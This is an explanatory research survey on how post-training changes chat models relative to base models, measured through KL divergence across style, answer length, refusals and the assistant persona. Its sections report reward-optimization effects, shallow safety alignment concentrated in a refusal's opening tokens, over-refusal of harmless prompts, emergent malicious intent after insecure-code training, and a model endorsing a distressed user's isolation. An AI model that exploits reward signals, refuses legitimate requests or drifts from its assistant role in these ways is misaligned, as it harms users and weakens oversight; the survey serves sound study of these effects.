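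Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, used probabilities instead of ranks. They had Qwen3-0.6B-Base solve mathematics problems and, at each position, calculated the cross-entropy between its predictions and those of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. The disagreement was highly concentrated, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.936 across six benchmarks. The coefficient is 0 when the disagreement is spread evenly and close to 1 when a few positions account for nearly all of it.

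This supports the idea that a few tokens account for most of the difference. But the measure averages over text that the base model writes, weights by the base model's probabilities, and includes the base model's own entropy, so it isn't the policy's KL divergence from its reference. One model is also 13 times the size of the other, so post-training explains only part of the gap between them.

### Layout, templates and grammar

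Layout is easy to recognise as style, and post-trained models format their responses in strongly consistent ways. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the wording of responses with "xxx" and kept only markdown, the marks that produce headings, bold text and lists. A classifier could still identify with high accuracy which chat or instruction-tuned model had written a response. The markdown was of little help in identifying base models.

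Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, searched for tokens with high KL between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Most of their examples concern layout. After one prefix, the newer release opened an equation with two dollar signs in all 20 samples, while the older one used a single dollar sign in all 20. In another example, one release used headings where the other used bold text. The share of responses with a table rose from 0.7% in the older release to 13.9% in the newer one.

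Both releases are post-trained, so this comparison doesn't measure the distance from a base model. The search divided each position's KL by the sum of the two models' entropies, which favors positions where both entropies are low. Layout conventions often appear at such positions, so the search may have found more of them than a ranking by KL alone would have.

Post-training doesn't always add markdown formatting. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), ten essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B contained 28 markdown features, while ten by the instruction-tuned version contained 5.

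*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared text from 13 models with human writing and found that the models used headings 169 times as often on average. One small model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, accounts for almost all of that average, and the other twelve average about eight times the human rate. Across four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the change in an overall measure of stylistic excess ranged from −14% to +1,194%. None of the changes was statistically significant, which Mahapatra takes as evidence that tuning doesn't worsen the excess. But with such wide variation, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

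Mahapatra attributes the excess to what people ask chatbots for. Prompts mostly ask for explanations, and explanatory documents contain more headings and lists than text in general. A heading can therefore be far more common in chatbot responses than in the training data and still be quite likely under the base model after such a prompt. Only its probability after the prompt affects the KL divergence.

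Chat templates can add divergence too. A template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, using special tokens that *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) lists separately from ordinary text. A base model may have seen few or none of these tokens. If it gives the end-of-turn marker a probability of one in a million where the chat model is certain to stop, that single token adds 13.8 nats. Letting each model stop in its own way would avoid this. The markers before the response are part of the prompt and add nothing themselves, but they can change the base model's predictions for everything after them.

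Differences in grammar are harder to see in a list of shifted words. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) had Llama 3 and GPT-4o models continue human texts, then compared their writing with human writing on a set of grammatical and rhetorical features chosen by the linguist Douglas Biber. Instruction-tuned models differed more from human writing than base models did. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the door open", two to five times as often as people did.

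Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, also gave models the first 500 words of human texts to continue. Of the models they tested in English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B stayed closest to the human style. They also compared GPT-3.5's chat version with a version that only completes text. The two differed most in fiction and little in news and academic prose. Both had been through RLHF, so this isn't a clean comparison with a base model. Sampling temperature had no systematic effect on style.

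A list of shifted words can understate style, because a rank count could miss most of a grammatical habit. If the chat model raises the chance of a participle from 2% to 6% where another word remains the most likely, the position still counts as unshifted but adds about 0.027 nats to the divergence. A hundred such positions would add about 2.7 nats with no shifted tokens.

### When a connective changes the answer

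The same list can also overstate how much of the difference is style. Lin and colleagues judged what tuning had taught by looking at which words shifted. Words such as "However" and "Wait" look stylistic on a list, but in a response they can steer the text toward an objection or a second check of the working.

Suppose a base model, partway through a problem, continues with "So" 90% of the time and "Wait" 10% of the time. It reaches the right answer 20% of the time after "So" and 80% of the time after "Wait", or 26% overall. A policy that always writes "Wait" and then continues as the base model would is right 80% of the time. Its entire divergence from the base model, 2.3 nats, is on a word that looks like style, not on the numbers in the answer. But that word changes how often the answer is right, so the outcome KL (the divergence measured only over right and wrong answers) is 0.64 nats.

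Fei and colleagues tested this kind of effect by letting a small chat model insert words into a large base model's text. Whenever the probability of the base model's most likely next word fell below a threshold, the small model supplied one word, then the base model continued. In one problem, 43 children tried out for a basketball team, 26 got called back, and the task was to find how many didn't make the team. Llama-2-70b alone answered 21. With inserted words that included "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", it worked through the steps and reached 17.

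On GSM8K as a whole, Llama-2-70b solved 10.0% of problems alone and 46.2% with the inserted words, close to the 48.5% solved by its own chat version. The small chat model solved 25.5% by itself, so it can't simply have supplied the answers. Some of the gain may come from stopping at the answer, since the scoring took the last number in each response and a base model that wrote another number after a correct answer would be marked wrong.

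Shen and colleagues did something similar with their two Qwen models. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model took over for one token wherever the disagreement spiked, often to write a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". Words to do with planning made up 1.9% of the base model's text but a third of the inserted tokens. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Who writes the tokens | Accuracy |
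|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base alone | 13.0% |
| Larger model writes about 4%, at spikes in disagreement | 29.1% |
| Larger model writes 25%, at random positions | 26.4% |
| Larger model writes about 13%, at spikes in disagreement | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B reasoning version alone | 43.4% |

Help from a stronger model isn't the whole explanation, because inserting its tokens in the right places improved the score more than inserting about six times as many in random places. But the larger model still chose the tokens, and its greater ability probably contributed to the score of 52.4%.

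In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had the base model write every word. At about 5–12% of tokens, they pushed its internal activations in a direction associated with a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. They used the reasoning model to choose when to do this and which direction to use. The method recovered about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained by SFT on another model's reasoning.

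Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly taught models when to use steps the base model could already perform, while SFT taught new ones. The low figure could partly reflect the limits of steering. Still, Li and colleagues found mostly "wait" and "perhaps" in one of these SFT models, so a short list of words that look stylistic doesn't show that training changed little else.

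### Restyling a base model with a prompt

If most of what a chat model learned is style, a few examples in the prompt should give a base model much of the same behavior. Lin and colleagues tested this with a fixed prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three sample answers. Each answer addresses the question, makes its points, often in a numbered list, and ends with a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

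Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with plain examples and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the chat version's 4.47. Mistral-7b with URIAL scored 4.63, above the 4.44 of its own instruction-tuned version. The gap between plain and restyled examples suggests that style accounted for much of the score, although URIAL also added the general instructions. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that coding, mathematics and interactive tasks might still need tuning.

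The advantage was smaller in a later test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared more models on MT-Bench, which asks a question and a follow-up and scores each reply out of 10:

| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
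| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Replies to follow-up questions were weak partly because the examples showed only single exchanges. With two-turn examples, the score for Llama-3.1-8B's second reply rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's. Adding more good examples of single exchanges improved the first reply, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

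Zhao and colleagues also found that sampling settings accounted for some of the base model's performance. When it always chose the most likely token and repetition was penalized, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored about 6.5 on the first reply without any examples, compared with 7.0 with URIAL. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) got a base model to follow instructions by combining it with a short hand-written program that changes the scores of a few words and markdown marks, penalizes repeated words and makes the response more likely to end.

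The examples needed suitable content as well as the right style. When Zhao and colleagues paired each of the three sample questions with an answer to a different question of the same type, Mistral's score fell from 6.99 to 6.24. With answers from other types of task, whose style didn't fit either, it fell to 4.13. *ListQA* (2026), which tested models on factual questions with lists as answers, found that base models picked up list formatting moderately well from a few examples, but that their instruction-tuned versions still gave substantially better answers.

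None of these scores measures divergence, and two models can get the same score with very different text. A more direct test would give the URIAL prompt to the reference model only, then measure how much the chat model's KL divergence from it drops. The drop, in nats, would estimate how much of the divergence three examples and a page of instructions can account for.

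## Do longer answers reflect a goal, or do they only raise the total?

Chat models often write longer answers after preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Longer answers tend to have a larger total KL divergence, partly because the total is a sum over tokens. Training can also favor length, since reward models and judges have often scored longer answers higher. Neither effect requires the policy to have length as a goal.

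### What dividing by length fixes and hides

Suppose that at every position, a policy drops the unlikely tokens that together hold 5% of the reference model's probability. It then diverges from the reference by $\ln(1/0.95)\approx 0.05$ nats per token. A 200-token answer has a total divergence of about 10 nats and an 800-token answer has about 40, although the policy makes the same small change at every token.

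Dividing by length gives 0.05 nats per token in both cases, which is a fairer measure of how much the next-token predictions have changed. But the average doesn't show where the change is. The fixed greeting that added 9.2 nats averages 0.18 nats per token over a 50-token answer and 0.009 over a 1,000-token one. Padding can also lower the average while raising the total. If a policy adds 600 tokens at 0.01 nats each to a 200-token answer at 0.05, the total rises from 10 nats to 16, but the average falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The limit on how far outcomes can change still depends on the total.

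The per-token average also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a 100-token answer and a 900-token answer each have a log-ratio of 20 nats between policy and reference. Averaging the two per-token values gives 0.11 nats per token, while dividing the combined 40 nats by the combined 1,000 tokens gives 0.04. A paper that reports KL per token therefore needs to specify the averaging method.

### The cost of stopping later

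A policy can write longer answers just by lowering the probability of the marker that ends a response. Suppose the reference stops with probability 1/200 at each position, so its answers average 200 tokens. The policy stops with probability 1/800 and otherwise chooses words exactly as the reference does. Its answers average 800 tokens, but the whole change costs little:

$$800\left[\frac{1}{800}\ln\frac{1/800}{1/200}+\frac{799}{800}\ln\frac{799/800}{199/200}\right]\approx 1.6\text{ nats}$$

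Extra length adds little divergence here because the reference never assigns a high probability to ending the answer. Real answers have natural endings, where the reference may be likely to stop. If it stops 95% of the time after a complete answer and the policy always continues, continuing once adds $\ln(1/0.05)$, or 3.0 nats. If the reference is just as likely to stop after each further sentence, continuing ten times in a row adds 30 nats.

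### When training rewards length

*A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early study of length in RLHF. They started from Llama-7B models fine-tuned with SFT and used three preference datasets, covering long-form question answering (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then optimized against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped responses into 20-token length bands and compared rewards within each band before and after PPO.

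They also ran PPO with no learned reward at all, scoring each response only on how close it came to a target length. Simulated judges then compared both kinds of trained model with the starting model:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
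| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, although the simulated judges may themselves have favored long answers. Length-only training also changed more than length. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer responses than length-only training did, but won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Without a KL penalty, length-only training won 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

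Tripling the KL penalty in ordinary PPO cut the average answer length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120. On Stack it fell only from 257 to 250, and on RLCD it rose from 94 to 97. The stopping example suggests why a penalty might not prevent longer answers. If answers stopped at random, raising the average length from 59 tokens to 97 would add only about 0.15 nats of KL divergence.

The human and automatic preferences in the data only slightly favored longer responses. Always choosing the longer response would have matched 56% of the labels on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data by length, PPO produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the simulated judges preferred them to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time.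 On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length was still 0.62 after balancing.

DPO can amplify a small preference for length too. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) examines a dialogue dataset in which preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. A model trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the sum over tokens. DPO scores a response by its total log-ratio between policy and reference, so a long preferred response can gain a large lead just by having more terms, which affects what training selects.

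### Newer reward models and judges

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. All five models had a significant length bias. The oldest design favored padded answers, while several newer ones penalized them and could rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected.

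Whether language models used as judges appear to prefer longer answers depends on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found correlations below 0.011 between their verdicts and the difference in length between the answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better, and scored judges from −1 (always chose the shorter answer) to 1 (always chose the longer). Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, although both had correlations near zero in the other study. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. In ordinary pairs, content varies along with length, so a correlation near zero doesn't rule out a preference for padding.

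When the longer answer really was more complete, all five of Soumik's judges chose it at least 88% of the time. Four of the five also strongly favored markdown over plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Training against such a judge could therefore select for headings and bold text directly.

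Evaluators have tried to remove the effect of length from their comparisons. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a length-controlled win rate, calculated by fitting a regression to judges' preferences and then removing the length term. Another method, AdapAlpaca, compares responses of similar length. Its developers argue that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information. If so, correcting for length can also remove credit for useful detail.

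### Length explains only part of the KL

If verbosity accounted for most of the divergence, models with equally long answers should have similar KL. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between answer length and KL. They compared DPO runs that had a length penalty and a weaker KL penalty with standard DPO runs that had a strong KL penalty and equally long answers. The length-penalized runs had significantly higher KL, and their win rates were up to about 20% better. Something other than length accounted for the additional divergence, some of which seems to have improved the answers.

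In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods on summarization, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In most runs, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Correcting for length changed the win rate at a given KL but didn't prevent the fall, and at low KL the corrected model did worse than the standard one. Training therefore overexploited other features besides length.

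Rafailov and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the log-ratio between policy and reference as a function of response length. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. They infer that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. This fits the fact that stopping later takes little KL divergence, but the regression can't establish it, because the policy that differed by 0.05 nats at every token would fit such a line perfectly even if training had never rewarded length.

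Low KL can also mean that training did very little. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compared DPO with two length-normalized methods. At their best settings, the length-normalized methods produced shorter answers and lower KL from the SFT model than DPO. Across the top 10% of settings, ordinary DPO had the lower KL because many of its runs learned little beyond the SFT model.

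### Length that no reward paid for

In RLVR, answers can grow longer even when the reward depends only on the final result, because of how the algorithm weights tokens. Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length. If two wrong answers each have a group-relative score of −1, every token in a 200-token answer gets a weight of −0.005, and every token in a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001. Training therefore penalizes each token of the longer wrong answer less. Among correct answers, the same division favors shorter ones.

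Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with and without it. Under standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as reward rose more slowly. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removed the division by length and a second normalization, which made wrong answers substantially shorter while preserving accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, so the problem isn't limited to GRPO.

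The size of the length bias varies. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in a variant called GSPO. In a small test reported in *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left correct answers at about 212 tokens and lengthened wrong ones from 281 to 295. Wrong answers were already longer before training, so a length gap alone doesn't show that the algorithm caused it. Researchers often treat longer outputs as a sign that a model is learning to reason, but *RL in Name Only?* (2025) warns that longer wrong answers can produce the same trend.

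### Padding and useful working

Sometimes a model needs the extra text to get the answer right. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In one setting, a quarter of the training examples worked through the string bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The model learned to produce the same mixture. Its long answers were correct, but its short answers were guesses that were right half the time.

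Now suppose each round of further training keeps only the correct responses and trains the model to imitate them. Long answers were 25% of all responses but 40% of the correct ones. The model still can't compute parity in one step, so its short answers to new strings remain guesses, and the next round favors long answers again. The odds of a long answer double each round, so their share rises to 57% and then 73%. In experiments on 50-bit strings, the model's most likely answer went from chance accuracy to 100% correct as its length grew from 1 token to 50.

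The reward had no term for length. A policy that always writes the long answer has a KL of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, from the pretrained model. Accuracy rises from 62.5% to 100%, so the outcome KL is 0.47 nats. The other 0.92 nats fall in the within-outcome term, even though the longer working makes the accuracy gain possible. Tsilivis and colleagues saw similar growth in length and accuracy when they trained models on multiplication and grade-school mathematics.

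Shortening answers is a direct way to tell padding from useful working. A policy restricted to short answers on the parity task would go back to guessing, so the longer text is useful there. When Liu and colleagues changed the loss to shorten wrong answers, accuracy held up, so much of the removed text probably contributed little to accuracy.

### Is rewarded length still optimization?

One might object that when reward makes answers longer, the added divergence is optimization by definition, so it shouldn't count as mere style. This is right about training, since choosing the longest of eight drafts is as much selection as choosing the most accurate one. If the outcome is length, all 1.6 nats in the stopping example are outcome KL, because the two models write the same kind of text at any given length.

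But the fact that training selected for longer answers doesn't show that the policy pursues length as a goal. In the stopping example, a lower probability on one token is enough to make answers longer.

A better sign of goal pursuit would be a policy that switched to another method when its usual one was blocked. Training can produce something that looks like this. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed in the runs without a penalty.

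Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. A length penalty discourages hedging, and Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with uncertainty. The search for another source of reward took place during training, over 600 steps in which the algorithm sampled responses, scored them and adjusted the weights. The finished model could have learned only to hedge less, without any representation of the reward.

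## Are refusals and the assistant persona only style?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Lin and colleagues found words of apology and refusal among the shifted tokens, along with greetings and list markers, but a refusal changes what users get as well as how the response reads. The assistant persona, the helpful character that a chat model presents, is harder to classify because a character can have preferences as well as habits of speech.

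### The decision to refuse and its wording

Suppose a reference model refuses 2% of harmful requests of some kind, and safety training raises this to 98%. If the outcome is whether the model refuses, the outcome KL is

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98}\approx 3.7\text{ nats}$$

Suppose the trained policy also opens every refusal with a stock sentence that the reference uses in one refusal out of 500. This adds $\ln 500$, or about 6.2 nats, to each refusal. Since 98% of the responses are refusals, it adds an average of 6.1 nats per response, which brings the total divergence to 9.8 nats. Only 38% of that total comes from the decision to refuse. A policy that refused just as often, but with the reference's usual variety of wording, would withhold the same help with a divergence of 3.7 nats.

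These figures apply only to the harmful requests. If those requests make up 1% of a test set and the policy matches the reference on everything else, the overall average divergence is about 0.1 nats. A near-total reversal on the requests that matter most for safety can therefore add very little to the average.

Whether a refusal is useful also depends on the request, because refusing a harmless question deprives the user of an answer, however politely the model declines. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to assess whether a request is harmful before answering it. On three sets of harmless prompts, their model wrongly refused an average of 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training data cut this to 22%, while the average safety score fell only from 99.0 to 96.1.

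### Where the divergence falls

The best-known measurements of refusals by token position are in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Qi, Panda and colleagues gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma 7B model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then compared each chat model with its base model on harmful answers that another model had written. The KL divergence between the two was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They called this pattern *shallow safety alignment*.

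The early peak doesn't show how much of the change is wording, because the decision to refuse and the stock phrase occupy the same tokens. In the invented example, the reference refuses 2% of the time and opens one refusal in 500 with the stock sentence, which makes one response in 25,000. If the policy continues as the reference would after that opening, all 9.8 nats fall on the opening.

Another test by Qi and colleagues shows that these tokens determine whether a model refuses. They took two base models with no safety training, started each response with a few words of refusal, and let the model write the rest. Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time on its own, 14.4% after "I apologize" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the figures were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. The longer opening, which leaves less room for an answer, reduced harmful responses more in both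 models.

The pattern also appears in diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a response over several steps and need not work from left to right. *A2D* (2025) compared two such models with their base model and found that divergence was high at the earliest steps of generation, then fell quickly. This happened whichever rule the models used to choose the next blank, so high divergence seems to be tied to the words a model generates first, wherever they appear in the response.

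### Why training changes the opening most

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this concentration at the start of a response to how a base model continues text. Once a response has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts more refusal, so training has less to change. In SFT, an example pushes up the score of its next token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and a later word 0.99, the first word gets 99 times as large a push as the later one.

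Lyu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with small enough training steps, SFT and DPO leave predictions at later positions close to the base model's. The main assumption is that the base model is almost certain of every later token. They tested this on two Llama base models, using 256 harmful instructions with paired responses. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but they describe typical values as around 0.5, well short of certainty. At 0.5, training still pushes a later token about half as hard as it possibly could. The theory therefore explains why the change is greatest at the start better than it explains how sharply the change falls afterward.

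*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a more general reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive training signals from more of the response. This would apply to any text a model learns to write, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that divergence also fades over the course of ordinary answers.

### Training that changes later tokens

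Developers can spread the change further through a response. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trained models to return to a refusal even after starting a harmful response. This training produced a larger divergence from the original model than DPO did, and spread it more evenly over later tokens. Giving extra weight to important refusal words increased the divergence further.

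*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. Across three models, its staged training method lowered the total about three times as much as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

Both papers measured the change on responses they had chosen in advance, whereas the policy's KL divergence is an average over responses the policy generates. Suppose a policy starts a harmful answer once in a million responses, and further training adds 400 nats of divergence after that opening. The policy's KL divergence rises by only 0.0004 nats. Deeper safety training can therefore greatly change how a model behaves in rare situations while barely changing its KL divergence.

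In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model is trained to write an assessment of the request and record an explicit decision before responding. The divergence between models with and without this training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. More of the divergence therefore comes before the response, where the model is working out what to do. But some of it could come from the format of the assessment, which a model without this training would be unlikely to use.

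### Can a word list separate safety from style?

Two 2026 papers compared a model with a copy of itself whose prompt contained safety instructions. The differences show the effect of the instructions rather than of post-training, but they can still help identify the words involved. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 500 harmful prompts and found that the KL divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about 30. It was high on words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and also on "Title" and the asterisks that open bold text. Bold text is layout in an ordinary answer, but at the start of a response to a harmful request it can mean that the model has begun to comply.

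Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, tried to separate safety changes from other changes. About 8% of tokens accounted for more than 80% of the KL. They classed 71.0% of those tokens, which held 51.7% of the group's KL, as irrelevant to safety. During training, the tokens they classed as safety-critical held on average only 7.3% of the KL over whole responses. They concluded that stylistic changes account for most of the divergence.

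Their own experiments make that conclusion less secure. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on one class of token at a time and measured its average score on four safety tests, where higher is safer:

| Tokens used in training | Classed as | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 54.4 |
| Function words and punctuation | Neutral | 75.6 |
| Same top choice, different confidence | Neutral | 79.3 |
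| Other changes of word | Neutral | 79.1 |
| Turns from compliance to refusal | Safety-critical | 78.0 |
| Words that begin a safety check | Safety-critical | 89.3 |
| Words naming a risk or a refusal | Safety-critical | 83.9 |

Training on any one class of tokens improved safety by more than 20 points, even for the three classes that were supposed to be neutral. Liu, Sun and colleagues recommend training on the safety-critical classes because they produced this gain with far fewer tokens. But if training on the neutral tokens alone makes a model refuse more harmful requests, those tokens carry information about whether to refuse. The 7.3% figure is therefore poor evidence that the other 92.7% of tokens are only style.

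### Persona as a choice of speaker

A base model can write as many speakers because its training text contains many. One way to describe post-training is as a choice among them. If the base model gives a speaker probability $p$, a policy that always writes as that speaker diverges from the base model by at most $\ln(1/p)$ nats. This limit is the same whether the speakers differ in manner or in what they decide.

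If an adviser in a long transcript makes 20 decisions, and the base model chooses between a cautious and a risky option independently each time with even odds, a policy that always takes the cautious option is $20\ln 2$, or 13.9 nats, from the base model. If instead the adviser is cautious every time in 1% of the base model's transcripts and chooses at random in the rest, a policy that always writes as the cautious adviser is only 4.6 nats away. That is less than the 6.2 nats for the stock refusal sentence, yet the policy changes about half of the 20 decisions. If the outcome is the full list of decisions, almost all of the 4.6 nats are outcome KL.

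A persona can change a model's wording a lot without changing its decisions. If a policy answers every arithmetic question in the voice of a pirate but gets the same questions right as the reference model, its divergence may be large while its outcome KL for correctness is zero. A persona can change style, decisions or both, and the size of the divergence doesn't show which.

### The persona selection model

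In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, develop this idea into an account of AI assistants. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit the general idea to earlier writers. On this account, users can predict much of an assistant's behaviour from the Assistant's traits, including its beliefs and goals.

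Some of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from how training on a narrow task generalizes. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a character who writes such code unprompted is plausibly malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer suggests malice, and the broader misbehaviour doesn't appear. That difference is hard to explain if training only teaches wording, because the responses are the same in both cases.

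Models' internal activity also suggests that post-training reuses characters from pre-training. Researchers can often break this activity into *features*, patterns that respond to a particular concept. Features found in a base model usually work in its post-trained version too, and features that represent sarcasm or secrecy in human characters can produce the same behaviour in the Assistant. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Some of those features relate to refusal, so safety training may do more than select an existing character.

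Marks and colleagues point out that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is. They also reject the strictest version of their account, in which a post-trained model only predicts text from a chosen speaker. This matters for divergence because the $\ln(1/p)$ limit holds only if post-training leaves the speaker exactly as it was in the base model. They expect that their account may hold less well as developers scale up post-training, although they hadn't noticed this during 2025.

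### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the persona in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations over each role's responses to get one vector per role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most.

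In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as evaluator and reviewer, with the default Assistant close to one end. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* by subtracting the average of the role vectors from the default Assistant's average activation. The resulting direction was similar to the one from the component analysis.

Much of this structure seems to come from pre-training. The base version of Gemma had nearly identical main directions when it read the same responses. Lu and colleagues also added the axis from post-trained Gemma and Llama models to the activations of their base models. When a base model then completed "My job is to", it more often described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose.

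Moving along the axis changes both a model's style and its behavior. Pushing a post-trained model far from the Assistant end often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues also kept activations from falling below a typical Assistant value on the axis. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that cast the model in harmful roles, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests.

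Simulated conversations showed a similar link. Qwen and Llama stayed near the Assistant end when the user asked for help with code, but drifted away when the user described emotional distress. In one of these conversations, Llama came to support the user's wish to withdraw from other people. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same messages with the restraint, the model suggested that the user seek contact with others. This change in advice suggests that the persona is more than a manner of speaking.

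Distance from the Assistant is still a crude guide to behavior. In Qwen, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the demon role led to more harmful responses. The axis also measures activations rather than probabilities, so a position on it can't be converted into nats. Lu and colleagues list further limits: the three models tested were not frontier models and did no extended reasoning, the distressed users were simulated, and a single linear direction probably misses part of the persona.

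### Where would the goals be?

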